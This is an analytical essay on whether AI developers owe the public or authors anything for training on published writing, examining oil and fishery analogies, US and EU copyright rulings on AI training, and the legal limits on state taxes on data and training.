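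Suppose two developers train on the same free web pages and sell equally good chatbots. For a given amount of use, one spends $60 and the other, which pays more for its chips, spends $80. Competition holds the price at about $80, so the first developer earns $20 and the second earns nothing. Neither could have built its chatbot without the text, but both have it, so the first developer's $20 comes from its cheaper chips. It could as easily have come from better engineers, or from a deal that put the chatbot on a billion phones. The benefit of the free text goes to customers, who would pay more if both developers had to buy it.

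Text produces rent for a developer when its rivals cannot get it, and for an owner such as Reddit that can shut developers out. A small group of developers might also keep prices well above cost because few others can afford to build a competing model. They would then keep some of the value of public text that competition would otherwise pass to customers. In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans treats companies' ability to trade data with one another as the biggest influence on how AI markets turn out.

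A government could tax all of these profits without working out which input they came from, as Norway does with oil. But the tax would also fall on profits from market power or good luck with chips, so the government could not describe the revenue as payment for text.

Supporters of a public share can object that this reasoning favours chip makers, who could refuse to sell, over writers, who never had that chance. But markets do divide money this way. A petrol engine needs air as much as petrol, yet drivers pay only for the petrol, so being indispensable is not enough to earn a share of the profits. Supporters could better reply that people worked to produce the text but not the air. But this means giving up the comparison with oil, which also formed without human effort.

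### Something that people made

The Norwegian energy minister says that the petroleum belongs to the Norwegian people. The public's claim is strong partly because nobody made the oil, so no one else has a claim to it based on work. Every blog post and novel has a writer, and calling them a natural resource treats the writer's work as if a developer had found it in the ground. On this point the comparison supports the Authors Guild more than it supports Sanders.

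Text, unlike oil, is made by people, but this only partly supports authors' claims to payment, because much of what a model learns is not any particular author's work. No one author can claim English grammar, the habit of putting the answer before the explanation, or the fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. A model picks these up from millions of texts. They are the part of the training data most like oil, and a shared claim suits them better than an individual one. But developers can answer that nobody has ever had to pay for grammar or facts, whereas governments have long claimed ownership of oil. Authors have their best case where a model has learned something that only a few texts contain, such as a novelist's plots or a reporter's discoveries.

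People usually credit the phrase "data is the new oil" to the British mathematician Clive Humby in 2006, although Brauner (2024), in *Taxation of Information and the Data Revolution*, notes that its exact source is disputed. *The Economist* brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2017, when it called data the world's most valuable resource. Humby was talking about refining, not ownership. Farronato recalls that Edwin Drake's Pennsylvania well, drilled in 1859, soon shut because crude oil was good for little except lamps and sold too cheaply to cover the cost. Oil became valuable over the following decades as engineers learned to turn it into petrol and plastics. This version of the comparison suits AI developers because they do the refining.

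Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two scholars of media, object to describing data as a raw material. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019) they call the way companies collect it "data colonialism", because they think companies treat the record of people's lives as European colonisers treated land, as though it were there for the taking. They compare websites' terms of service with the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it, before taking their land. Their subject is mainly personal data rather than published writing, and they object to the collection itself, so a dividend would not satisfy them. Copying text also differs from colonisation in an important way, since a writer whose essay is copied still has it. But the comparison identifies a weakness in the argument for an Alaskan fund, whose supporters accept that text is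 there to be extracted and dispute only how to divide the proceeds.

### Next year's supply

The amount of oil in the ground is fixed, but people write more text every year, and what they write may depend on how AI companies behave. A fishery is a better comparison in this respect.

A stock of 1,000 tonnes of fish that grows by 20 per cent a year can supply a catch of 200 tonnes every year for ever. If boats catch 300 tonnes a year instead, the stock falls to 900 tonnes after one year, 780 after two and 636 after three, and only about 7 tonnes remain after six. Every skipper may see this coming, but one who leaves fish in the sea mostly leaves them for other boats. Governments therefore limit the catch or charge for it so that there will be fish next year, rather than to collect payment for fish that people ate long ago.

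Developers could be in the same position. Suppose the blogger's readers start asking a chatbot about their gears, and she loses her advertising income and stops writing. Nobody then explains how to repair next year's bicycles, and every developer's next model is worse as a result. A developer that paid her to continue would bear the whole cost, while its rivals trained on the new posts for free. Each developer might prefer that they all paid, but still not pay. This comparison gives the best reason for a compulsory charge on the whole industry, because it holds even if text never runs out and the public doesn't own it.

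Text can also get worse without getting scarcer. Farronato points out that models now produce some of the material that later models will learn from, which raises doubts about its quality and variety. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a related problem in which test questions leak into training data and the test stops measuring anything. They call this practical rivalry, because one developer's use makes the data less useful to others even though every copy is intact.

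Unlike catching a fish, copying a post removes nothing, and the blogger loses income only when a chatbot takes her readers. A developer that trained on her posts to build software for translating medieval Latin would do her no harm, but a fee on copying would charge that developer as much as the maker of the chatbot. A fee on chatbots that answer readers' questions would fit the problem better.

How the money is spent also matters much more for AI than for fishing. A fishing charge can protect the stock even if the government spends the revenue on roads, because the boats catch less. A charge on AI that paid for roads, or for an equal dividend, would do little to keep the blogger writing. To protect next year's supply, the money would have to reach people who are still writing, or at least give others a reason to start. By this reasoning, the heirs of a novelist who died in 1990 would have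 no claim, and neither would someone who gave up blogging in 2012, however much the models had learned from the novels or the blog.

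## Who owns published writing

A government can charge AI companies so that people keep writing, even if it doesn't own what they write. But a royalty requires an owner, and the legal owner differs between parts of the same blog post.

### What copyright covers

Suppose the bicycle blogger discovers, after a month of trying, that a quarter turn of one small screw stops most chains from rattling. She publishes the trick and adds that a badly adjusted bicycle sounds like a cutlery drawer falling downstairs. She owns the joke, her wording and the way she arranged the explanation, and her heirs will own them for 70 years after her death. Nobody owns the fact about the screw, so another blogger can explain the trick in his own words without mentioning her.

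American copyright law doesn't protect facts, ideas, methods or discoveries, however original they are. It doesn't protect style either, so one blogger may imitate another's humor. Novelists get wider protection because they invent their characters and events. A film studio can't retell a novel scene by scene with new dialogue without permission, but anyone can write about a weary detective in short, gloomy sentences.

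In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled that the work of collecting facts does not make them property. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its customers. Feist asked eleven telephone companies for licences to use their listings in a directory covering all their areas, and only Rural refused. Feist copied Rural's listings anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 matched Rural's, including four for people Rural had invented to catch copiers.

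The Supreme Court ruled for Feist. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that copyright requires originality, meaning that the author created the work with at least a little creativity. Nobody creates a telephone number by writing it down, and putting names in alphabetical order takes no creativity. Some lower courts had protected directories to reward the labour of compiling them, but the Court rejected that theory.

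European law does reward some of this labour. Since 1996, someone who invests substantially in collecting or checking data has had a 15-year right to stop others from extracting large parts of the resulting database. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the right in 2004 by ruling that money spent on creating the data does not count towards that investment.

Copyright can protect the wording of a joke in a manual, but not a fact about a screw. A developer's computer cannot learn the fact without also copying the joke, so courts must decide whether the law excuses the copy.

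### Owning the news

American law came closest to recognising published information as property in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). During the First World War, the British and French governments barred the International News Service, William Randolph Hearst's agency, from sending news over their cables. Its staff in the eastern United States then took the Associated Press's war news from bulletin boards and early editions and telegraphed it west. Because of the time difference, Hearst's papers in California could print it as early as the papers that had paid for it.

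In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the US Supreme Court ruled for the Associated Press even though the agency could not own the facts it reported. Justice Mahlon Pitney called fresh news "quasi property" between competitors. Readers could repeat it to anyone, but a rival agency could not sell it while it was still news, because the rival would be trying "to reap where it has not sown".

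Many writers would describe AI developers in the same words. But later judges have mostly sided with Justice Louis Brandeis, who argued in dissent that published knowledge becomes "free as the air to common use" and that Congress was better placed than judges to create exceptions. In 1929 Judge Learned Hand refused similar protection to a silk maker whose patterns a rival had copied. He confined the 1918 ruling to cases very much like it, since a broader rule would have let judges grant monopolies that Congress had chosen not to grant. The Copyright Act of 1976 overrode most state laws that duplicate copyright.

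A narrow version of the rule survives. In 1997 a federal appeals court let Motorola sell pagers that showed live basketball scores, because the supplier of the scores had gathered them from broadcasts at its own expense. The court left open a claim for anyone who gathers time-sensitive information at a cost and faces a direct competitor whose free riding threatens the gatherer's whole business.

A hot news claim would be almost useless against training, because a model learns mostly from text that is months or years old. It fits better when a chatbot looks up a reporter's story on the morning it appears and retells it to people who would otherwise have read the newspaper.

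### Land that the state already had

Sanders pointed to Alaska and Norway as models for his plan. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, DeHaven (2026) objects that the Alaska and Norway funds grew from oil and minerals that "the government already owned or controlled".

When Alaska became a state in 1959, Congress let it choose more than 100 million acres of federal land and keep the minerals. The state's largest oil field was later found under land it had chosen. Norway claimed its offshore oil only shortly before its oil industry began. An American company asked to explore the Norwegian seabed in 1962, and the next year the Norwegian parliament passed a law making the state the owner of whatever lay beneath it, which it could do because nobody else owned it.

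No government owns its citizens' posts the way many governments own oil and minerals. The closest parallel is Crown copyright, under which the British state owns what its civil servants write at work, and it lets people reuse most of that writing for free.

Supporters of a public share who call text a common resource can mean either that nobody owns it or that the public does. Nobody owns the open sea, so anyone may sail on it and nobody can charge for its use. Alaska's oil land belongs to the state, which can keep companies out and so can charge them for access. Facts and grammar are like the open sea. A royalty requires an owner who can refuse access, as Alaska can, and the sentiment that knowledge is shared does not make the public such an owner.

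DeHaven's objection is much weaker against a tax, which the Bloomberg Tax column on Alaska proposed, because governments also tax oil they do not own. He shows that Alaska and Norway are poor precedents for taking half of a company's shares, but not that a government must own text before it can tax its use. Someone who says that the public *owns* the text, however, is making a moral claim or asking for a new law.

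### What a new law would take from authors

In 1934 Parliament declared that all the oil and gas under Britain belonged to the Crown, even under private land, and it paid the landowners nothing. Few of them lost much, because companies had found hardly any oil in Britain. Four years later Parliament took over the country's unmined coal, from which landowners had been earning royalties for centuries, and paid them about £66 million.

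HarperCollins already sells training rights, much as British landowners sold the right to mine their coal. The blogger has no such sales, and is closer to a British landowner in 1934, when the state took ownership of oil still in the ground.

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts have not settled how far this protects copyright, but the Supreme Court applied it to trade secrets in 1984, and copyright owners can claim compensation when the federal government uses their work without permission. Compensation normally equals market value. If Congress took over the right to license a book for training, the government would owe the author and publisher roughly what they could have earned from licensing it. The government could charge developers the same amount, but all of it would go to compensation,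 leaving nothing for the public.

The blogger's compensation might be close to zero, judging by a 2003 Supreme Court ruling on client money held by lawyers. Lawyers often hold small sums for a few weeks. One client's money can't earn enough interest to cover the bank's charges, but thousands of clients' money in a single account earns a good deal. Washington State made lawyers pool these sums and spent the interest on legal aid. The Court ruled, five to four, that the state owed the clients nothing, since none of them could have earned any interest after bank charges on their own.

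Billions of blog posts are in much the same position, worth little separately but a lot together. Congress could try the same argument if it took over the right to license them, though nobody has tested it on copyright. The argument would weaken once a collecting society could pay bloggers, because they would then have something to lose. It would also fail against the governments of foreign writers, which could complain that the law broke copyright treaties.

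A more modest law could charge only for writing that nobody owns. Since 1958, people in Argentina who publish or perform works whose copyright has expired have paid a fee to a national arts fund. Such a fee takes nothing from any author, but it makes people pay to use works that would otherwise be free.

A statutory licence would leave copyright with the authors but remove any power they have to refuse training on their work. If training without permission is already lawful, they have no such power, and Congress would be taking no right from them.

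### What American judges have decided

American judges determine whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The first and last usually decide the case. Judges are more likely to find fair use if the copy serves a new purpose and does not replace sales of the original.

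In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over Claude's training. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that training on books was fair use because the model learned from them to write something different, and the authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. He also approved the scanning, which only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. The authors feared a flood of competing books, but Alsup compared this to complaining about schools teaching children to write.

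The judge did not excuse the pirated copies. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent library, even when it had decided not to train on them, and each one replaced a copy it could have bought. Anthropic later settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. The thirteen authors who sued lost, but Chhabria's reasoning could help many others. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was a bad one, because teaching children doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing books with little effort. He thought training on protected books without permission would often be unlawful, because the model's output could flood the market for them even if no single output copied anything. His examples of books at risk included typical romance and spy novels.

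The thirteen authors barely made this argument and offered almost no evidence for it. They argued instead that Llama, Meta's model, could reproduce their books, but in tests it produced no more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria answered, as Alsup had, that this claim assumed the right they were trying to prove.

The judges agreed that training does something new with a book, and disagreed about whether competition from the model's writing counts against it. I put more weight on Chhabria's view of the economics, since a novelist loses the same sale whether or not the competing novel borrows a sentence from hers. But copyright does not usually protect against that kind of competition, and higher courts have not yet decided whether it should here.

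According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use considered a legal search tool, not a chatbot. The tool, made by ROSS, answered questions by showing passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. To teach it which passages answered which questions, ROSS hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write of each point of law in an opinion. The trial judge found that ROSS had copied 2,243 headnotes.

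Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She and her two colleagues held that Westlaw's headnotes were creative enough for copyright. They also held that copying them was not fair use, because ROSS used them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS's advertisements compared the two services, and some law firms switched.

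The headnotes are a borderline case under *Feist*. Westlaw instructs its editors to be brief and generally to follow the court's own language, which leaves little room for creativity. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the judges' handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If a point of law has only a few sensible summaries, copyright in a summary comes close to ownership of the law itself.

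Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, thinks the reasoning in the ruling against ROSS also threatens chatbot makers. The ruling does undermine Lemley and Casey's argument that copying in order to learn is normally fair, because ROSS lost even though its tool never showed users a headnote. But the judges noted that the tool generated no new text, and a chatbot does far more than compete with one publisher. The ruling helps publishers of legal summaries and reference works most. Thomson Reuters also argued on appeal that ROSS harmed a new market for licensing training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*. If accepted, that argument would help every publisher that sells such licences.

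The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, which a federal court in New York is hearing together, were still pending in November 2026. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times* and novelists such as John Grisham and George R. R. Martin. The *Times* complaint includes long passages of its articles that ChatGPT reproduced almost word for word, which is evidence the California plaintiffs lacked. OpenAI says the newspaper got these passages only by manipulating the system with many attempts. Neither the California rulings nor the ROSS decision binds the New York court.

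### The European opt-out

In the EU, developers rely on specific exceptions for text and data mining instead of a general defence like fair use (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for mining, even commercially. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" for getting information, such as patterns, from digital text and data. This definition describes AI training fairly well, although the directive is older than ChatGPT.

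The exception applies only if rights holders can opt out, as IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026) notes. For work on the open web, the directive's example of a proper opt-out is a machine-readable notice. A separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out.

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had downloaded one of his pictures while assembling a free dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The picture came from a stock agency whose website prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION under both exceptions, the law firm Freshfields reports. The judges held that the agency's notice was not machine-readable. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the rights holder has to post a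 notice that software can read, and the developer has to prove that it complies with such notices.

The lower court suggested in 2024 that a notice in ordinary language might be enough, since AI software can read one. That seems the fairer rule, because a company that sells a model able to summarise a contract can hardly claim it could not understand "no scraping". Under the Hamburg ruling, a sentence on the blogger's home page would not protect her posts. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) describes the decision as the first serious judicial treatment of the question, and says there is still no workable way to opt out. The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026 (Deutschlandfunk, *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training*, 2026) and will rule on 17 December (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026).

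A Munich court was harder on developers in November 2025, when GEMA, a German collecting society for music, won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court considered creating the training data, training the model and using it later as separate stages. The judges reasoned that data mining ends when the analysis ends, so the copyright exception for data mining did not cover lyrics that stayed in the model, where they amounted to a copy.

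GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The court barred Suno from copying the songs or training on them without consent, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno owes damages, but the court has not yet set the amount. Neither Munich ruling is final.

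The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the directive, and it now has its first case about generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher funded by advertising, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the evidence, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini added a pool, with measurements, that the article did not mention.

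Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, published his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles (Szpunar, 2026). He answers them anyway and concludes that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also thinks the exception passes the three-step test, although authors receive no payment under it. A developer must still have lawful access to the works, which rules out obvious pirate sites (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026).

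Szpunar is stricter about a chatbot's answers. Like Company relied on a separate right that the EU gives press publishers for two years after publication. This right revives a little of the 1918 idea by protecting publishers' investment in the news, but it does not protect the facts. Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to everyone implicitly license their reuse. In his view, a publisher would have a claim if the chatbot got round a paywall or a similar barrier, or if its answer followed an article's wording and form so closely that the user no longer needed to read the original. The dolphin summary probably does not meet this test.

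His advice does not bind the judges. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the advice assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. The same doubt applies to the opt-out, because a publisher can earn money by refusing only if the developer needs its text badly enough to make an offer.

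### What the rulings would mean for the three views

| If training on published text... | The public is owed a share | Authors are owed payment under licence | Nothing is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| is lawful without permission | Possible through a tax, with no author's right in the way | Needs a new law, such as a learnright | Correct in law |
| is unlawful when the model damages the work's market | Possible for text outside that rule | Holds for authors who can prove the damage | Holds for most of the web |
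| is lawful unless the owner opts out | Possible for text whose owners stay silent | Helps owners who opt out and have text that developers need | Holds for owners who stay silent |
| always needs permission | Limited to unowned text, unless the state compensates authors | Correct in law | Holds only for unowned or openly licensed text |

Supporters of a public fund have an awkward interest in authors losing the dispute over whether AI training needs their permission. If it does, the fee for a novel belongs to the novelist, and a government that diverts the fee to the fund has to compensate her. Otherwise, the government can tax the whole value of the text, and nobody can say it has taken that value from its owner.

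Even if authors won completely in court, the blogger would receive very little for past copying. An American has to register a copyright before suing over it, and someone who registers only after the copying can't claim the fixed damages that make lawsuits worthwhile. She would have to prove her actual loss, which might be a few dollars, judging by the figures for collective licences. The Anthropic settlement covered only books with registered copyrights. The people who say that nothing is owed would be wrong about the law, but developers would still pay almost nothing for most of the old web.

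## Can governments tax the use of published writing?

Most of Montana's coal lies under federal land, and since 1921 the state has taxed the coal that companies mine there. This kind of tax, called a severance tax, requires only the power to tax, so a government could charge developers for training on published writing without settling who owns it. It would still need a measurable basis for the tax, and American courts limit which measures states may use and whom they may charge.

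### Taxes on collecting data

In *Data Extraction Taxes* (2026), Andrew Appleby, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, applies the severance tax to data. He thinks ordinary taxes may miss much of what companies earn from information about their users. For states that want a separate tax on those earnings, he prefers taxing data extraction to taxing digital advertising. According to the summary on TaxProf Blog, his design covers the base (what the state counts), the rate, the sourcing rules (which state may tax which activity) and the method of collection. The design is for state taxes on user data, not on published text.

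Oil is fairly easy to tax. Alaska values barrels at the wellhead, wells don't move, and only a few producers file returns. Data has no similar point at which to value it, so New York's bill S4959, introduced in February 2021, would have taxed companies each month on the number of New Yorkers whose data they collected. A company would have owed nothing for the first million people and 5 cents each for the next million, with the rate rising in steps to 50 cents for each person above 10 million. A company with data on 15 million New Yorkers would have owed $4.75 million a month, whether it held one email address or ten years of searches for each of them.

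Tax Notes lists simplicity among the bill's strengths, because a company would not have had to measure the volume or value of its data. The tax would also have covered only people whose main home was in New York, so nobody would have had to divide a company's income among the states.

New York never enacted the bill, but others borrowed from it. A tax scholar quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Checking In on Data Taxes and Related Reforms* (2026) calls Chicago's social media tax "very much modeled on" it. Illinois will start charging platforms in January 2027. At the rates EY (2026) gives, a platform with a million Illinois users would owe $165,000 a month. The Tax Foundation objects that the law is unclear about what it taxes, since one part refers to users whose data a platform collects and another to its average number of monthly users.

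Washington State's data broker bill, which Leahey criticised in Bloomberg Law, was closer to a severance tax because it would have charged companies for collecting personal data rather than keeping it. Washington has since extended its sales tax to some advertising services instead.

### Counting texts instead of people

Unlike a person, a text doesn't have one main home. Suppose the bicycle blogger lives in Ohio and keeps her site on a server in Virginia, and a California company copies it to train a model in Texas. New York's method doesn't determine which state should tax the copying. A state could base the tax on how many of its residents use the finished chatbot, but then the developer would owe the same amount whether it had licensed all of its training text or none of it.

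A state could tax the number of tokens instead. At a dollar per million, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 would cost Meta $15 million. But the state would have to decide whether to charge again when the developer repeats a text during training or reuses it for the next model. It would also need to see the developer's training records, whereas anyone can estimate how many people use a social network.

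*Defining the goal of a data tax* (Parsons, 2025) distinguishes a tax meant to reduce data collection and the harm it does from one meant to raise money. Economists call the first kind a Pigouvian tax, and a tax on pollution is the usual example. A Pigouvian tax collects less money the more it succeeds, whereas a tax meant to raise money works best if companies continue the taxed activity.

Collecting fewer of people's shopping records protects their privacy, but training AI on less published writing would protect almost nobody's privacy and would probably make the models worse. A tax on published text would therefore mainly raise money, and a government that only wants money could tax AI companies' sales or profits, which it already measures.

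Frieden and Lindholm (2024) make a similar point about California's proposed "Data Extraction Mitigation Fee" in *A State DAT Relabeled a Digital Barter Tax Is Still Bad Tax*, arguing that despite its name it was a tax on advertising that businesses buy. Its defenders said that users pay for free services with their data, so a state could treat the exchange as a barter and tax it. *State Digital Services Taxes* gives the example of Mary, a lawyer who searches Google for work clothes. She pays nothing, and Google learns what she wants. That reasoning does not fit published text well, because a developer that copies the blogger's posts gives her nothing in return.

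### Which state may tax the training

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that states may not burden that commerce unfairly. Since *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), a state tax on such commerce has had to pass four tests. The activity must have a substantial connection with the state, and the state must tax only its fair share. The tax must not discriminate against interstate commerce, and it must bear a fair relation to the services the state provides.

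The Supreme Court upheld Montana's coal tax in 1981, in *Commonwealth Edison v. Montana*. The tax could reach 30 per cent of the contract price, and Montana shipped 90 per cent of its coal elsewhere, so power companies complained that people in other states were paying Montana's taxes. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Court answered that the rate was the same wherever the coal went. It left the question of whether 30 per cent was too much to legislatures. Nobody argued that other states were entitled to tax part of the mining, because "the severance can occur in no other state".

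Courts would accept a tax on training more readily than one on any other base, but training is also the easiest base for companies to move, since it can occur in any state with a large data centre. If Texas taxed training in Texas, its legal position would be nearly as good as Montana's was for its coal tax. But developers could train their next model in Oklahoma, which a coal company cannot do with a seam.

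A state could instead tax models sold to its residents. Suppose Ohio charged 2 per cent of the whole cost of training any model sold there. If all fifty states did the same, a model sold nationwide would owe 100 per cent of its training cost, while a model sold only in Ohio would owe 2 per cent. Courts reject a tax that would put interstate business at that disadvantage if every state copied it. Ohio could tax only the part of the value that comes from Ohio, such as sales to Ohioans.

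Maryland ignored part of this rule when it introduced the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021. It taxed only advertising revenue earned in Maryland, but it set the rate by a company's worldwide revenue, from 2.5 per cent at $100 million to 10 per cent above $15 billion. In *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), a Maryland Tax Court judge compared two companies that each earned $10 million from digital advertising in the state. The smaller company would owe $250,000 and the larger one $1 million. He held that Maryland was in effect taxing activity outside the state. He also held that the tax discriminated against out-of-state companies, because hardly any Maryland company was large enough to pay it.

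Maryland had cited a 2021 decision in which Washington's highest court upheld an extra 1.2 per cent tax on banks with at least $1 billion of worldwide net income. The Maryland judge thought that case was different, partly because smaller banks already paid a basic tax and the extra rate was fixed. A state AI tax that exempted developers with low global revenue, as Sanders's federal bill does, would therefore run a real risk of being struck down. A federal tax would not face this risk, because the Commerce Clause restrains only the states.

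### Online and offline

Congress added another limit on states in 1998, when it passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act to protect a young industry. A state may not tax electronic commerce unless it generally taxes "similar property, goods, services, or information accomplished through other means". The act's definition of electronic commerce includes free deliveries, so a developer's free download of a blog may count. Scanning printed books, as Anthropic did with millions of them, does not use the internet, so a state that taxed developers for collecting web pages but not for scanning books would invite a lawsuit.

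Whether a state could tax chatbot sales would depend on which offline products or services count as similar. The Maryland judge held that the state could not tax online advertisements and spare printed ones, because both have the same purpose of getting people to buy things. By that test, a chatbot's answer to a legal question resembles a lawyer's letter, and most states do not charge sales tax on legal advice.

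Other judges have compared how the services work. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Ad Tax on Constitutional and ITFA Grounds* (2026) notes that a California appeals court let a city tax streaming even though it did not tax DVD rentals. In 2023 an Arizona court upheld a tax on payroll software from the company ADP, although the state had not taxed the same work when ADP's staff did it by hand. The court attributed the difference to automation, not the internet, and compared it to paying for a washing machine instead of paying someone to wash clothes. That reasoning would help a state that wanted to tax AI.

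The Maryland judge suggested that a uniform sales tax on all advertising might have survived. The equivalent for AI would be a tax on all writing and advice, whether a machine or a person produced it, so novelists would pay the tax that was supposed to compensate them.

Chicago's tax also faces a challenge under the Act from NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also relies on the Commerce Clause and the First Amendment. Several tax scholars think courts should read the Act narrowly, because the industry it protects is no longer young and Congress loses nothing by limiting the states' revenue.

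### Charging for copying

Published text raises a problem that personal data mostly does not, because federal copyright law overrides conflicting state laws. The Copyright Act expressly overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright. A plain tax gives nobody the power to stop copying, so that rule probably doesn't apply to it. In *Fox Film Corp. v. Doyal* (1932), the Supreme Court let Georgia tax a film company's income from copyrights.

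A state's legal position would be much weaker if it gave developers permission to copy in return for the money. Only Congress can create a statutory licence for copyrighted work, so Ohio could not enact Raghavan and Schneier's whole scheme by itself. Maryland passed a milder law in 2021 that required publishers that sold e-books to the public to license them to libraries on reasonable terms. A federal judge ruled the following year that the law interfered with the publishers' rights under copyright law.

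Courts have not decided whether a state may impose a tax that applies only to copying permitted by fair use. Developers could argue that Congress left such copying free and that a state may not charge for it. The state could reply that fair use settles only what a copier owes the author, and that a comedian whose parody is fair use still pays tax on ticket sales. This reply is convincing for a tax on AI companies' sales but less so for a charge on each copied page, which resembles a copyright fee paid to the state instead of the author.

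### Taxes on the press

Newspapers pay ordinary business taxes, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down taxes that single them out. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), it rejected a 2 per cent Louisiana tax on advertising in newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Thirteen papers had to pay, and twelve of them had opposed Huey Long, the politician who dominated the state.

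Minnesota showed no such motive when it taxed paper and ink and exempted the first $100,000 worth each publisher used in a year. The exemption left 11 publishers to pay the tax in 1974, and the owner of the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected, according to the 1983 opinion on FindLaw. The Court struck down that tax too, because a government that can tax a few publishers separately can use that power to threaten them, even if it never does.

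A tax on training text would resemble Minnesota's tax on paper and ink. It would charge for a material used to produce writing, and an exemption for small developers would leave a handful of companies paying nearly all of it. The comparison matters only if courts treat an AI developer as a speaker. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit against Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. If other judges decide that such output is speech, the government would need a compelling reason for a special tax. Raising money would not be enough, because the government could do that by taxing businesses generally.

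Exempting publications by subject is even riskier. Arkansas taxed general magazines but exempted religious, professional, trade and sports journals, so officials had to read a magazine to know whether it was taxable. In *Arkansas Writers' Project, Inc. v. Ragland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated the freedom of the press. A state that charged for training on novels but not on textbooks would have the same problem.

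Maryland's advertising tax exempted news organisations, but not companies that mainly republished other people's material. In a case brought by the streaming service Peacock, the Maryland Tax Court held that this breached the First Amendment, partly because the law did not define "news". The state had relied on *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers, because the tax was general and did not threaten particular ideas. The judge suggested that Maryland might safely exempt non-profit organisations instead. An AI tax could exempt university researchers in the same way, without anyone examining what they study.

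Maryland had also forbidden companies to show the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. A federal appeals court struck down that ban in 2025, again under the First Amendment. An AI company that raised its prices to cover a training tax could therefore list the tax on its invoices.

### Training that has already happened

Developers have already trained on most of the old web, so supporters of payment often want a tax to cover past training. The Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws does not apply to taxes. Courts consider whether a retroactive tax has a rational purpose and how far back it goes.

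In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), an executor bought 1.5 million shares for an estate and sold them to an employee share plan two days later at a loss, because the sale earned the estate a large tax deduction under the law at the time. Congress closed the loophole about a year later and applied the change to sales already made. The Supreme Court upheld this as a modest correction of a mistake. Justice O'Connor agreed, but thought that applying a tax change more than a year before the legislative session would raise serious constitutional questions. On her view, a law passed in 2027 could cover training done in 2026, but it would be constitutionally doubtful for it to cover the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

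The Court has been less willing to uphold retroactive taxes that are completely new. In 1928 it refused to let Congress apply the first federal gift tax to a gift made shortly before the law passed, and in *Carlton* it distinguished that case partly because the gift tax was wholly new, as a charge on AI training would be. The Court also rejected a retroactive charge in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Eastern had left the coal business in 1965, and in 1992 Congress ordered it to help pay for retired miners' health care. Five justices found this unconstitutional, though they did not agree on why.

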